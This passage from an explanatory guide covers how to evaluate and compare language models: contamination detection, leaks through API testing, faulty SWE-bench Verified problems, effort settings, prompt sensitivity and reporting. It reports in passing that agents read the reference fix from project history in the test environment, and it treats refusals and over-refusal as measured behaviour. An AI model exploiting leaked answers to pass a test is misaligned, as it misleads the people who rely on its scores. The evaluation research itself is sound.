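$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - b_i)}}$$

For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted the formula once with a single ability per language model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then predicted answers they had held back. The table shows how much the separate abilities improved the predictions, measured by AUC. (AUC is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than an incorrect one.)

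| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Treating reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities helped no more than treating two reasoning benchmarks as separate. Refusal and over-refusal (declining harmless requests) did need to be treated as separate abilities, which makes sense because a very cautious model does well on refusal and badly on over-refusal.

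This correlation doesn't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing, because the open models in the study ranged from 0.5 to 685 billion weights, and larger models tend to be better at nearly everything. Among children aged five to fifteen, height and vocabulary would also correlate strongly, because both increase with age. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't correct for general ability. But their result does weaken the common claim that one closed model is better at reasoning than another because it scored higher on a "reasoning" benchmark. The higher-scoring model may simply be stronger overall, so the score alone is little evidence that it is better at reasoning in particular.

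Weak agreement between safety benchmarks is also ambiguous, because each benchmark may measure a different behaviour well. One might test whether a model refuses to help with a weapon, and another whether it refuses to write an insult. Neither score would then measure "safety" as a whole.

### The effect of the answer format

Scores on two benchmarks can also correlate because the benchmarks use the same format. Desai and colleagues compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks in three formats: multiple choice, free text marked by exact match, and free text marked by a model judge. Correlations were higher between benchmarks that shared a format or were labelled as testing the same ability, but the coefficient for format was about twice as large (0.275, compared with 0.138 for the label). One multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests, not with the refusal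 tests marked by a judge.

The researchers tested whether accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, mostly reflects reasoning. Its average correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). A more capable model could therefore appear less biased just because it interprets the questions more accurately, and BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model.

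### Detecting contamination

A test that measured an ability well when it was new can stop doing so once its questions are public. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Suppose a model would get a share $a$ of the questions right unaided, but a share $c$ of the questions leaked and it now always gets those right. Its score will be

$$a + c(1-a)$$

If $a$ is 60% and one question in five leaked, the score is 68%.

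An evaluator with access to the training data could search it for the test questions. Developers of closed models, and many developers of open-weight models, don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in how the model behaves.

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, devised a test with a controlled rate of false alarms. It relies on the order of the questions in a benchmark usually being arbitrary. A model that never saw the benchmark has no reason to find the published order more probable than any other, but a model that trained on the file may have learned the order along with the questions. The auditor calculates the probability the model gives to the whole test in its published order, then does the same for $m$ random shuffles. If $k$ shuffles are more probable than the published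 order, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{k+1}{m+1}$$

If none of 99 shuffles is more probable than the published order, the p-value is 0.01. A faster version splits the benchmark into about 50 blocks, shuffles the questions within each, and checks whether, across blocks, the published order is more probable than the average shuffle.

To check their method, Oren and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets. The method detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times and missed all three that appeared once. In a further experiment, it detected about half of the sets that appeared two to four times. Missing a single copy may not matter much, since earlier research found that one copy hardly raises a model's score. A bigger limitation is that the method looks for the test file itself, in order, so it would miss a model that learned the answers from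 a forum discussion.

Although the paper has "black box" in its title, its method needs the probability that the model assigns to a text the auditor chooses. Closed APIs generally don't return this probability. Oren and colleagues ran the method only on open models, where they found little sign of contamination.

*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model has memorised a document, using only the text the model returns. The model predicts the next token of the document twice, once with similar documents from the same dataset placed before it and once without. The extra text usually improves predictions for an unfamiliar document but tends to worsen them for a memorised one. With a small open model, the extra text corrected two predictions and spoiled eleven on one patent text the model had seen in training, and corrected ten and spoiled one on another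 it hadn't seen.

Across 11 open models, this method separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.95, using 3,200 calls per dataset. However, the unseen datasets were all newer than the models' training data, so the method may partly be detecting recent text. Lau and colleagues reply that newness alone can hardly explain why relevant context makes predictions worse. They also tried the method on commercial APIs but describe those results as mainly exploratory and not always reliable.

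A clean result is hard to interpret with any of these methods. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, point out that "no evidence of contamination" can mean a clean benchmark or a weak audit. They estimate the smallest leaked share that an audit has an 80% chance of detecting as

$$\alpha_{\min} \approx \frac{2.49}{e\sqrt{m}}$$

where $m$ is now the number of questions and $e$ is the gap between the detector's average scores for seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations. For GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions and a gap of one standard deviation, the answer is about 18%, or 35 questions. That many leaked questions could raise a score of 60% by 7 points without the audit noticing. The formula was unreliable for small samples in Shihab and colleagues' own experiments, so this is only a rough guide. They also cite a study of 25 models in which only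 201 of 335 contamination audits reached the right verdict.

### Leaks through testing

Testing a closed model can itself cause contamination, because every request sends the provider a test question. Prompts with worked examples also include answers. An evaluator who uses another company's model as a judge may send that company the entire answer key.

The possibility that test data would end up in a model's training data was a serious concern in ChatGPT's first year. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 212 papers about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In 90 of them (42%), the researchers had used the ChatGPT website, whose terms allowed OpenAI to train on what users typed. Together, these researchers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets to OpenAI.

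OpenAI could have trained on those samples, but nobody outside the company knows how many it did train on. In calculating the total, Balloccu and colleagues also assumed that a paper used a whole dataset unless it mentioned using only part. Only about 5.6% of the samples, roughly 264,000, came from splits that the papers identified as test or development data. Nearly all the rest came from datasets that the papers didn't split.

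Balloccu and colleagues didn't count API use as a leak, because OpenAI's terms already ruled out training on API data. OpenAI still states that, since 1 March 2023, it has not trained on this data unless the customer opts in. By default it keeps prompts and replies in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and customers need its approval to have them excluded. Anthropic makes a similar promise for its API in *Is my data used for model training?*, with exceptions for customers who opt in or send feedback.

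Paying for API access can also keep a benchmark from leaking. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) let the company use prompts from the free service to improve its products, and let human reviewers read them, but ruled out using paid prompts this way. A student who tests a new benchmark on a free quota may therefore leak it.

Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret have less choice about data retention with some of the newest models. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts to Claude Fable 5.2 and its other most capable models for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Some customers can get a temporary exemption for their own internal business applications, but this may not cover a benchmark run. Anthropic's staff can't read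 the stored text by default, but they may review content that an automated system flags, and a test about dangerous chemistry could easily be flagged.

Outsiders can't verify that companies keep these promises. Still, a company that broke them would risk lawsuits and the loss of its business customers' trust to gain a few hundred test questions. For most benchmarks, the larger risk is that someone has posted the questions on the public web, where any developer can collect them.

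### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of whether models can repair software. It contains 500 problems from 12 public Python projects. The model gets a description of a fault and the code before the repair, and its solution passes if it satisfies tests that the model can't see. OpenAI built this version in 2024 to remove faulty problems, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates.

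In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentions, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify.

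The 59.4% applies only to these difficult problems, but the 82 faulty ones make up 16.4% of the 500-problem test. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left only 2.7 points to gain without passing faulty problems.

The faults also increased the effect of contamination on scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems, worth 6.2 points, that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that the Django software project had added this parameter in about version 4.1. A programmer who knows Django well might remember that too, so it isn't proof that the model had memorised the test, but it did reveal what the hidden tests would check.

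For more direct evidence, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem, looking for details they could know only from training. All three reproduced original repairs or exact wording from some problems. Given little more than a problem's ID, Gemini produced the changed lines of code and their line numbers. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check for this and reviewed the strongest cases by hand.

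This method needs only text, so an outsider with API access can use it too. It can prove that a model has seen particular problems, but it can't show how many points the model gained as a result. If the method finds no evidence, the model may still have seen the problems.

The benchmark may still have measured programming ability when models were solving a quarter or half of the problems, because faults in 82 of them could hardly explain the progress. The faults matter much more when two models score near 80% and are 2 points apart. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which its search had found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

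### Private, recent and rewritten questions

Keeping the questions private makes contamination much less likely, but outsiders then can't check the test. Anyone can open the SWE-bench Verified problem with "get_annotation" and see what is wrong with it. If the problems had been secret, other researchers would have had to trust their owner. The questions also stop being entirely private once the owner sends them to a closed model's API.

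A compromise is to divide the questions at random, publish one half and keep the other secret. Others can then inspect the published half and repeat the test on it. A model that does much better on the published half than on the secret half was probably trained on the published questions. But with 200 questions in each half and scores around 75%, the gap has to exceed about 8.5 points to be statistically significant, so a modest leak would go unnoticed.

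Evaluators can also use questions written after the model's training data ended, as Ku did with 77 law school admission questions. Anyone can repeat such a test on the same model, but the questions may be in the training data of a later model. To compare two models fairly, an evaluator needs questions newer than both models' training data. New questions are often scarce, and with only 77 of them, each mistake lowers the score by 1.3 percentage points.

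The developer supplies the cutoff date, and *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) warns that outsiders can't verify it. Later rounds of training can add newer material, and a model with web search can look up an answer posted yesterday.

Some benchmarks replace their questions regularly. Baack and colleagues point out that this makes the benchmarks harder to produce and means evaluators have to rerun older models to keep the scores comparable. Evaluators can't rerun a closed model that its provider has retired, so its old score can't be compared with scores on the new questions.

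Fresh variants are easier to reproduce. An evaluator can write a program that changes the names and numbers in a question and calculates the new answer, then publish the program instead of the questions. Other evaluators can use the same random seed to get the same test, or a new seed to get questions that no model has seen. This works well for arithmetic or logic puzzles but badly for most of GPQA-Diamond, where experts had to write and check each question.

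A lower score on the variants doesn't prove that a model had memorised the originals, because the variants may be harder. For example, multiplying 47 by 86 takes more work than multiplying 20 by 30. To check for this, researchers can give both sets to people, or to a model trained before the original test came out. If they score about the same on both sets but the model being tested does much worse on the variants, memorisation is the likelier explanation.

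New questions can't fix a test that measures the wrong ability. If BBQ used new names in place of Maria and John, a model could still score well by reading carefully. Desai and colleagues published their scores for all 53 models partly so that someone with a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and see which existing tests give similar results. Open-weight models are safer for this because a closed model may have changed or disappeared since Desai and colleagues tested it.

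## What makes a comparison between two models fair

The question of which of two models is better is ambiguous, even when the test is valid and neither model has seen the questions. An evaluator may want to know which model does better under identical conditions, which does better when each has the setup that suits it, or which company's service gives better answers as sold. The answers can differ, so a comparison can be fair for one of these purposes and unfair for another.

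### Identical conditions

*Artificial Effort* (2026) limited each of 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to 2,048 output tokens, including reasoning, and 120 seconds per reply. Replies that exceeded either limit counted as wrong. Models with adjustable reasoning ran at "high" effort, which let them spend up to 80% of the token limit, or about 1,640 tokens, on reasoning.

Giving every model the same token limit makes it hard for an evaluator to favour one, and makes the test easy to repeat. But a limit that is ample for one model can be too low for another. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash used 30,000 to 61,000 tokens of reasoning on a single call at high effort. That doesn't show how Gemini would do on a different task with a limit of 2,048 tokens, but a tight limit favours models that reason briefly. Scores under a tight limit are still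 useful to someone who needs cheap, fast answers.

Time limits can also make a comparison unfair. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on Terminal-Bench, where agents carry out tasks on a command line. They gave four open-weight models three to nine times the standard time because of how the hosting company served them. Under the standard limit, a slow server could have made a capable model score poorly.

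### Each model at its best

*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* ran each provider's model at its highest workable effort setting. Matching token counts instead would have forced models into settings they weren't designed for. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran at medium because at high its reasoning used up the 64,000-token output limit before it could finish the visible answer. Running all three models at high would have lowered Gemini's score because of unfinished replies. At medium, Gemini still beat the other two models at high.

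The weakness of this approach is that an evaluator can only choose the best of the setups they try. Someone who has worked with Claude for a year will probably find a better setup for Claude than for Gemini. It is fairer to give each model the same number of candidate setups and trial calls, and to score the chosen setups on questions that weren't used to choose them. Even so, Epoch AI warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks tuning the scaffold to the test.

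### The service as sold

A customer choosing between two products gets the filters, default settings and prompts added by the provider along with the model. Comparing the complete services directly addresses which product to choose, but the result applies to the whole service rather than the model alone.

A fair comparison is harder when a ranking lists services beside single models. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 93.18% on GPQA-Diamond when the questions it refused were passed to Claude Opus 4.8, and 55.56% when refusals were counted as wrong. One argument for ranking the higher score is that customers can turn on the same option and get those answers. But that score compares two models with one, and a rival tested alone might also have scored higher if a second model had answered the questions it refused or failed to finish.

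The lower figure isn't a fair measure of the model's knowledge either. If both figures come from the same replies, we can estimate Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered itself. The second model added 37.6 points, so Fable 5 refused at least 37.6% of the questions. Fable 5 got 55.6% right, so it refused at most 44.4%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore between 89% and 100%.

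That range still isn't comparable with another model's score on all 198 questions, because the refused questions were probably not a random selection. An evaluator could score both models on only the questions that Fable 5 answered, and limit the conclusion to those. In a ranking, the entry for the combined score should list the two models that produced it and the number of answers from each.

### Effort labels from different companies

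Setting two models to the same reasoning effort looks like an obvious way to equalise conditions. Sun and colleagues' results on AIME 2026, a school mathematics competition with 30 problems, show why it isn't. Each score is an average over ten attempts per problem:

| Effort setting | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 | Terra's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7.3% | 79.7% | −72.4 |
| low | 89.7% | 72.3% | +17.4 |
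| medium | 91.3% | 86.3% | +5.0 |
| high | 92.3% | 96.7% | −4.4 |
| xhigh | 97.0% | 97.3% | −0.3 |

An evaluator could make either model win by choosing which effort label to compare them at. The gaps at "medium" and above are small for a test with 30 problems, but the gaps at "none" and "low" are not. Claude Sonnet 5 did better at "none" than at "low", perhaps because it wrote out its working in the visible reply when it couldn't think privately.

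The labels don't refer to a common unit, and some exist only on certain models. GLM-5.2 offers "none", "high" and "max", while Kimi K3 offers "low", "high" and "max".

Leaving the effort setting out of requests doesn't make a comparison fair, because models have different defaults. Moon (2026) found in *The Price of Thinking* that the default effort is medium for the GPT-5.6 models and high for Claude Fable 5. Thinking settings also work differently across Anthropic's own models. According to Anthropic's documentation, a request that mentions neither effort nor thinking leaves thinking off in Claude Opus 4.8 but lets Claude Sonnet 5 decide how much to think. Claude Fable 5 rejects requests to turn thinking off.

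More reasoning effort also helps some models much more than others. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) had models decide whether proofs should pass. Raising Gemini 3.1 Pro from its default to high effort increased its reasoning from about 2,400 tokens to 10,400, but its agreement with the reference decisions stayed at 84%. GPT-OSS-120B's agreement rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at xhigh.

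### Matching cost or tokens

If labels don't match, the evaluator can compare models at the same number of tokens or the same cost. Tokens are a poor common unit because each provider divides text differently. Cost is measured in the same unit for every provider and is what customers pay, although prices also reflect each company's commercial decisions.

The evaluator has to measure the cost, because a model with a low price per token can still be expensive to run. Moon cites a study in which ordering models by list price gave the wrong order of actual cost in about a third of 336 comparisons. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, running AIME at the same five labels cost $29 for GPT-5.6 Terra and $217 for Claude Sonnet 5.

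Two models rarely have settings that cost exactly the same, but an evaluator can compare them at equal cost by mixing two settings of one model. Suppose model A scores 70% at 1 cent per question and 90% at 4 cents, while model B scores 80% at 2 cents. If the evaluator sends a random two thirds of the questions to A's cheaper setting and the rest to its more expensive one, A also costs 2 cents per question on average and would score about 77%, which is 3 points below B. For someone willing to pay 4 cents, A may be the better choice.

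Another measure is the cost per correct answer, which is the total bill divided by the number of correct answers. Moon ran several models on AIME 2026 with the effort left unspecified:

| Model | Correct | Cost per call | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28 of 30 | 2.3 cents | 2.5 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 137 of 150 | 7.0 cents | 7.7 cents |
| Claude Fable 5 | 30 of 30 | 21.6 cents | 21.6 cents |

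This measure, by which Terra looks like the better value, includes no cost for a wrong answer beyond the price of the call. It suits a student who can check answers and try again, but not a hospital, where one wrong answer may cost far more than 20 cents.

A cost difference of 1 cent per call between two models would be weak evidence that one is really cheaper. Moon ran Claude Sonnet 5 with high effort stated explicitly and with the setting left out, which the documentation describes as having the same effect. The explicit version still cost 1 cent more per call, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.0 cents. The explicit request always went first in each pair, so the order may have contributed.

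### When the prompt decides the winner

Once the evaluator has settled the other conditions, the choice of prompt can still decide which model wins. Suppose two models get these scores with three prompts that have the same meaning:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 74 | 78 | 77.3 |
| Model B | 77 | 78 | 75 | 76.7 |
| A minus B | +3 | −4 | +3 | +0.7 |

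The pairwise spread is the largest difference between the models minus the smallest. If $D(w)$ is A's score minus B's with prompt $w$, then

$$S_{AB} = \max_w D(w) - \min_w D(w)$$

which here is $3 - (-4) = 7$ points. The averages differ by less than a point, so the choice of prompt matters much more than the choice of model. Someone who used only prompt 1 would have reported a 3-point lead for A, and someone who used only prompt 2 a 4-point lead for B.

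The pairwise spread can't be worked out from each model's sensitivity alone. A's scores have a spread of 6 points and B's have a spread of 3, so the pairwise spread could have been anything from 3 to 9. It is small when the same prompts suit both models and large when different prompts suit each model.

As with a single model's spread, some of the pairwise spread is usually noise. With an independent random error of 3 points in each of the three differences, it would average about 5 points even if the prompts had no effect.

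### Rankings across paraphrases

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested this on a large scale with models that are now very old. They ran 16 small open-weight models on 39 tasks, with about 200 paraphrases of the instruction for most tasks. To see whether the paraphrases ranked the models in the same order, they used Kendall's $W$. Each model's ranks across the prompts add up to a rank sum, and $Q$ is the total of the squared distances between these sums and their average. $W$ divides $Q$ by the largest value it could have with $m$ prompts and $n$ models:

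$$W = \frac{Q}{Q_{\max}}, \qquad Q_{\max} = \frac{m^2\,n\,(n^2-1)}{12}$$

$W$ is 1 if every prompt gives the same ranking and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. In the example above, A's ranks are 1, 2 and 1, which sum to 4, and B's sum to 5, so $W$ is only 0.11.

On ten simple language tasks, such as naming a word without a certain letter, $W$ ranged from 0.27 to 0.54. On harder reasoning tasks, it was mostly between 0.7 and 0.9. In one case, the model T0pp ranked first with one paraphrase and ninth with another.

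A smaller test with four OpenAI models showed similar swings, but the marking probably caused some of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 4% when asked which of two words was longer, and 70% when the words were in quotation marks. Guessing would give about 50%, so the scoring script probably failed to recognise most of the replies to the version without them. Hua and colleagues later found that better marking made rankings much steadier on most of the tests they tried, so these results are weak evidence about how often rankings change today.

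The paper's advice on combining the scores is less dated. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest the average over prompts for developers who want to describe a model in general, and the best prompt for a company that will build one application and can tune its prompt. For a product with many uses, they multiply the best score by one minus the gap between the best and the average, so a model scores lower if its results vary more with the prompt. In the example, A leads by 0.7 points on average, by 2 points with each model's best prompt, and by 77.9 to 77.0 on the combined score. B scores higher with each model's worst prompt, 75 against 74.

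### Gemini and Claude on a power grid

With real closed models, the average and the best prompt can favour different models. Chen, Huang and Sun (2026), in *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation*, had models calculate the power flowing in a small electricity grid without tools, by repeating a textbook formula until the result settled. The table shows the share of 50 cases in which the answer was within 5% of the correct value:

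| Prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 54% | 38% | +16 |
| Description with a worked example | 40% | 38% | +2 |
| Numbered steps, with every iteration written out | 16% | 38% | −22 |
| Data in JSON, with every iteration written out | 22% | 38% | −16 |

The pairwise spread is 38 points. Gemini wins clearly if each model gets its best prompt, but Claude leads by 38% to 33% on average across the four prompts. The ranking also depends on the measure, since Gemini is ahead on average size of error even across all four prompts.

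Each score comes from a single run, and with 50 cases a 16-point lead could be due to chance. When Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 new cases and related prompts, Gemini scored best with a prompt that asked for every iteration, although its two worst prompts in the first experiment had also asked for this. Claude again scored about 38% with every format. The two experiments support the claim that Gemini's score depended heavily on the prompt, but they don't show which prompt a user should choose.

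### Estimating the whole distribution

Testing many prompts is expensive. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, which estimates a model's scores across a large set of templates from a small share of the possible calls. Its simplest form uses the formula Desai and colleagues used to predict a model's answers from its ability and each question's difficulty, but replaces the model's ability with the template's quality.

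The evaluator tests a sample of template-question pairs, chosen so that every template and every question comes up about equally often. The evaluator then fits the formula to those results to predict a mark for each skipped pair, and averages the real and predicted marks for each template to estimate its score.

PromptEval accurately estimated the distribution of MMLU scores across 100 prompt templates using 2% of the calls a full evaluation would take, as many as two ordinary runs with a single template. At the same rate, 100 templates on GPQA-Diamond would take about 400 calls instead of 19,800. The method needs only the marks for the model's answers, so it works through an API.

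Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could get, and the 5th as what an inexperienced user might get. Estimating the extremes takes more calls than estimating the median. The formula assumes that a good template helps on every question, but Sadrieh found that more than half the variation came from particular combinations of template and question. Predictions for single questions may therefore be poor even when the averages are good.

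Large leads appear to hold up when the prompt changes. In a test of 15 open-weight models with 100 prompt templates, Llama-3-70B-Instruct had the highest average score across MMLU's 57 subjects with every template. Within single subjects, however, most models' scores varied by around 10 points depending on the template. Using several prompts is therefore much more important when comparing models on one narrow subject than on a broad test.

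### Tools can make a comparison less stable

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, found that giving models tools often increases the effect of the prompt's wording, even though a calculator returns the same result however someone words the question. They tested six open-weight models with five wordings on questions about molecules, graphs, music, tables and mathematics.

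On the molecule questions, a program could compute each answer directly. When the models could call it, the median pairwise spread was 0.17, or 17 percentage points. When the researchers put the program's report in the prompt, it was 0.02. So the models could use the information about equally well with every wording, but the wording affected whether they asked for it. If $c$ is the share of questions on which a model calls a tool, and $a_1$ and $a_0$ are its accuracy with and without a call, then its overall accuracy is

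$$a = a_0 + c\,(a_1 - a_0)$$

Suppose a model gets 98% right when it calls the program and 45% when it doesn't. If a change of wording lowers its call rate from 95% to 60%, its accuracy falls from 95% to 77%. A rival that always calls the program, and is equally accurate when it does, stays at 98%. The rival's lead therefore grows from 3 points to 21, although neither model's knowledge of chemistry has changed.

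When models could use tools, the prompt's wording changed which model scored higher on the molecule questions in 4 of the 15 pairs. In those 4, each model in the pair led by more than 5 points with at least one wording. No pair changed order in this way when the models reasoned without tools. Telling models to give only the answer often led them to make fewer tool calls. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, called the program on at most 3% of questions with that instruction and on at least 61% with every other wording.

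The study included no closed models, so its figure of 0.17 can't be assumed to apply to them. Its main setup also had models write tool calls as plain text, while the large providers' APIs have a built-in format for them. When three of the six models used their own built-in format, they called the program on every molecule question and the extra spread disappeared. But on questions about tables, where the tools returned only intermediate values, Mistral-Small-24B's call rate still ranged from 28% to 90% across wordings.

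An evaluator who supplies the tools can apply the same method to closed models by logging how often each model calls the tools under each prompt wording, and by running the same questions with the tool's report already in the prompt. If two models score about the same with the report supplied but very differently without it, the gap comes from how they use tools.

### Scaffolds, memory and leaks

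For agents, the scaffold can matter more than the prompt's wording. According to Epoch AI, switching scaffolds changes scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. If two companies each use their own scaffold, a 5-point gap between their scores is little evidence that one model is better.

Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best systems can do. Even a standard scaffold can favor some models over others. For example, the official scaffold for ARC-AGI-3 discarded the model's reasoning after every move, which put models that rely on their earlier reasoning at a disadvantage.

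The computer the agent works on also affects the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of memory and processing power. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the benchmark's recommended amounts strictly enforced.

Up to about three times the recommended amounts, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes and hardly changed scores, because the model would have failed most of the crashed tasks anyway. Beyond that, the extra resources let the model solve tasks in new ways, such as by installing large software packages. Identical limits can still favour one model. On one statistics task, some models start by installing the standard tools and run out of memory, while others write the mathematics from scratch. On SWE-bench, which needs less memory,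 five times the baseline raised scores by only 1.54 points.

Anthropic concludes that leads of less than 3 points on agent leaderboards deserve scepticism unless the setups are documented and matched. That threshold seems a sensible minimum, but it accounts only for differences in hardware, and a different scaffold can change a score by much more.

Some agents can also find the answers in the test environment. Sun and colleagues tested eight models on 44 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, whose original files include the history of each software project and sometimes the fix itself. GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at xhigh effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, all eight models solved fewer tasks at their highest effort setting.

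Correcting the environment changed some comparisons. At the xhigh setting, Claude Sonnet 5 led GPT-5.6 Terra by 35 tasks to 32 in the original environment but trailed by 22 to 27 in the corrected one. With one attempt per task, some of that change may be due to chance. The researchers also counted any run that cost more than $5 as a failure, which penalises a more expensive model even when its solution works.

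### Paired intervals

When two models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question usually gives a much more precise result than comparing their overall scores. Suppose A gets 160 of 200 questions right and B gets 154. If the scores are treated as separate samples, the 3-point difference has a standard error of 4.1 points and a 95% interval from −5 to +11. But the two models probably get many of the same questions wrong. If only A is right on $b$ of the $n$ questions and only B on $c$, the standard error of the paired difference is about $\sqrt{b+c}/n$, as in Ku's test of shuffled options. With $b = 10$ and $c = 4$, this gives 1.9 points and an interval from about −0.7 to +6.7. If the models disagreed on 46 questions, 26 in A's favour and 20 in B's, the standard error would be 3.4 points, so pairing would help much less. The two models' separate intervals can overlap even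 when the paired difference is significant, as Sun and colleagues point out about their own results.

When there are several runs and prompts, a bootstrap is an easier way to get an interval for the difference between the models than a formula. The evaluator draws $n$ questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, and keeps all the results for each one, across both models and every prompt and run. The evaluator then recalculates the difference, repeats this 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Moon used this method so that five calls on each of 30 problems wouldn't count as 150 independent problems.

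Such an interval accounts for the choice of questions but not the choice of prompts. In the example with three prompts, if the prompts are a random sample of reasonable ones, the mean of the differences +3, −4 and +3 has a standard error of 2.3 points. With so few prompts, its 95% interval runs from about −9 to +11. Three prompts can show that the winner changes with the prompt, but they are far too few to show which model wins with most prompts.

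### How firm a ranking is

The same resampling can test a whole leaderboard. Sarkar ranked eight open-weight models by how consistently they identified the structure of a prompt, then repeatedly redrew the prompts, scored every model on the same draw and ranked them again. The last-placed model kept its place in 99% of the draws, the seventh in 86%, the top two in only 68% each, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. The ranking was therefore reliable for the worst models but not for the best, and the top-ranked model had results for only three prompts.

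Some choices, such as how to weight the parts of a combined score, affect a ranking without adding random error, so confidence intervals don't cover them. Version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. If one model leads another by 6 points in coding, trails by 4 in science and ties elsewhere, it comes out half a point ahead, though a chemist would reasonably prefer the other model. The index also gives 5% of its weight to avoiding wrong guesses on factual questions, so a model that guesses 40 percentage points less often gains 2 points overall. These weights are reasonable, but other reasonable weights could reverse a close result.

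### What a comparison should report

The checklist by Michaelov and colleagues starts with whether a paper's main claims depend on how a model will behave beyond the experiment. If they do, the authors should show that each system is clearly identified, known to be stable and available for others to test. A model behind an API usually doesn't meet these conditions unless the provider guarantees that the whole served system will stay the same. If the model doesn't meet them, the authors have to justify using it.

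According to the checklist, text output can be enough to choose the best model for one dataset, but broader claims about ability or robustness generally require the model's output probabilities. The checklist also warns against comparing a language model on its own with a closed product that can search the web.

For two closed models, a useful report would include:

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether the comparison is under identical conditions, at each model's best, or between services |
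| Models | The dated version requested, the name the API returned, the provider and the dates of the runs |
| Prompts | The full text of every template, system prompt, worked example and tool description |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, temperature, output limit and interface, including anything left at its default; for agents, also the scaffold, time limit and memory |
| Tuning | How many setups the evaluator tried for each model, and on which questions |
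| Errors | The number of refusals, cut-off replies, unreadable answers and failed requests, and how each counted |
| Results | Both models' scores with each of several prompts, the paired difference with its interval, and the measured cost |
| Raw outputs | Every reply, except where publishing it would leak a private test |
| Reference | The score of an open-weight model that the evaluator ran with the same script |

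Errors need care because they can affect one model more than the other. Moon sorted every call into one of five groups: correct, wrong, no answer because the model reached the output limit, no answer for another reason, and provider failure. A reader can then recalculate the score under a different rule.

A fair comparison also has to account for missing questions. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure issues. A model that solved 334 of the 477 would score 70.0%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

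When two groups have each tested a different closed model, running the same open-weight reference model in both setups helps show how much the setups differ. If the reference model scores 70% in one group's setup and 74% in the other's, the difference is large enough to explain a small gap between the closed models. Subtracting 4 points from the second group's result wouldn't properly correct for this, because a change of setup rarely affects two models equally. For a fair comparison, the groups would have to run both closed models in at least one of the setups.
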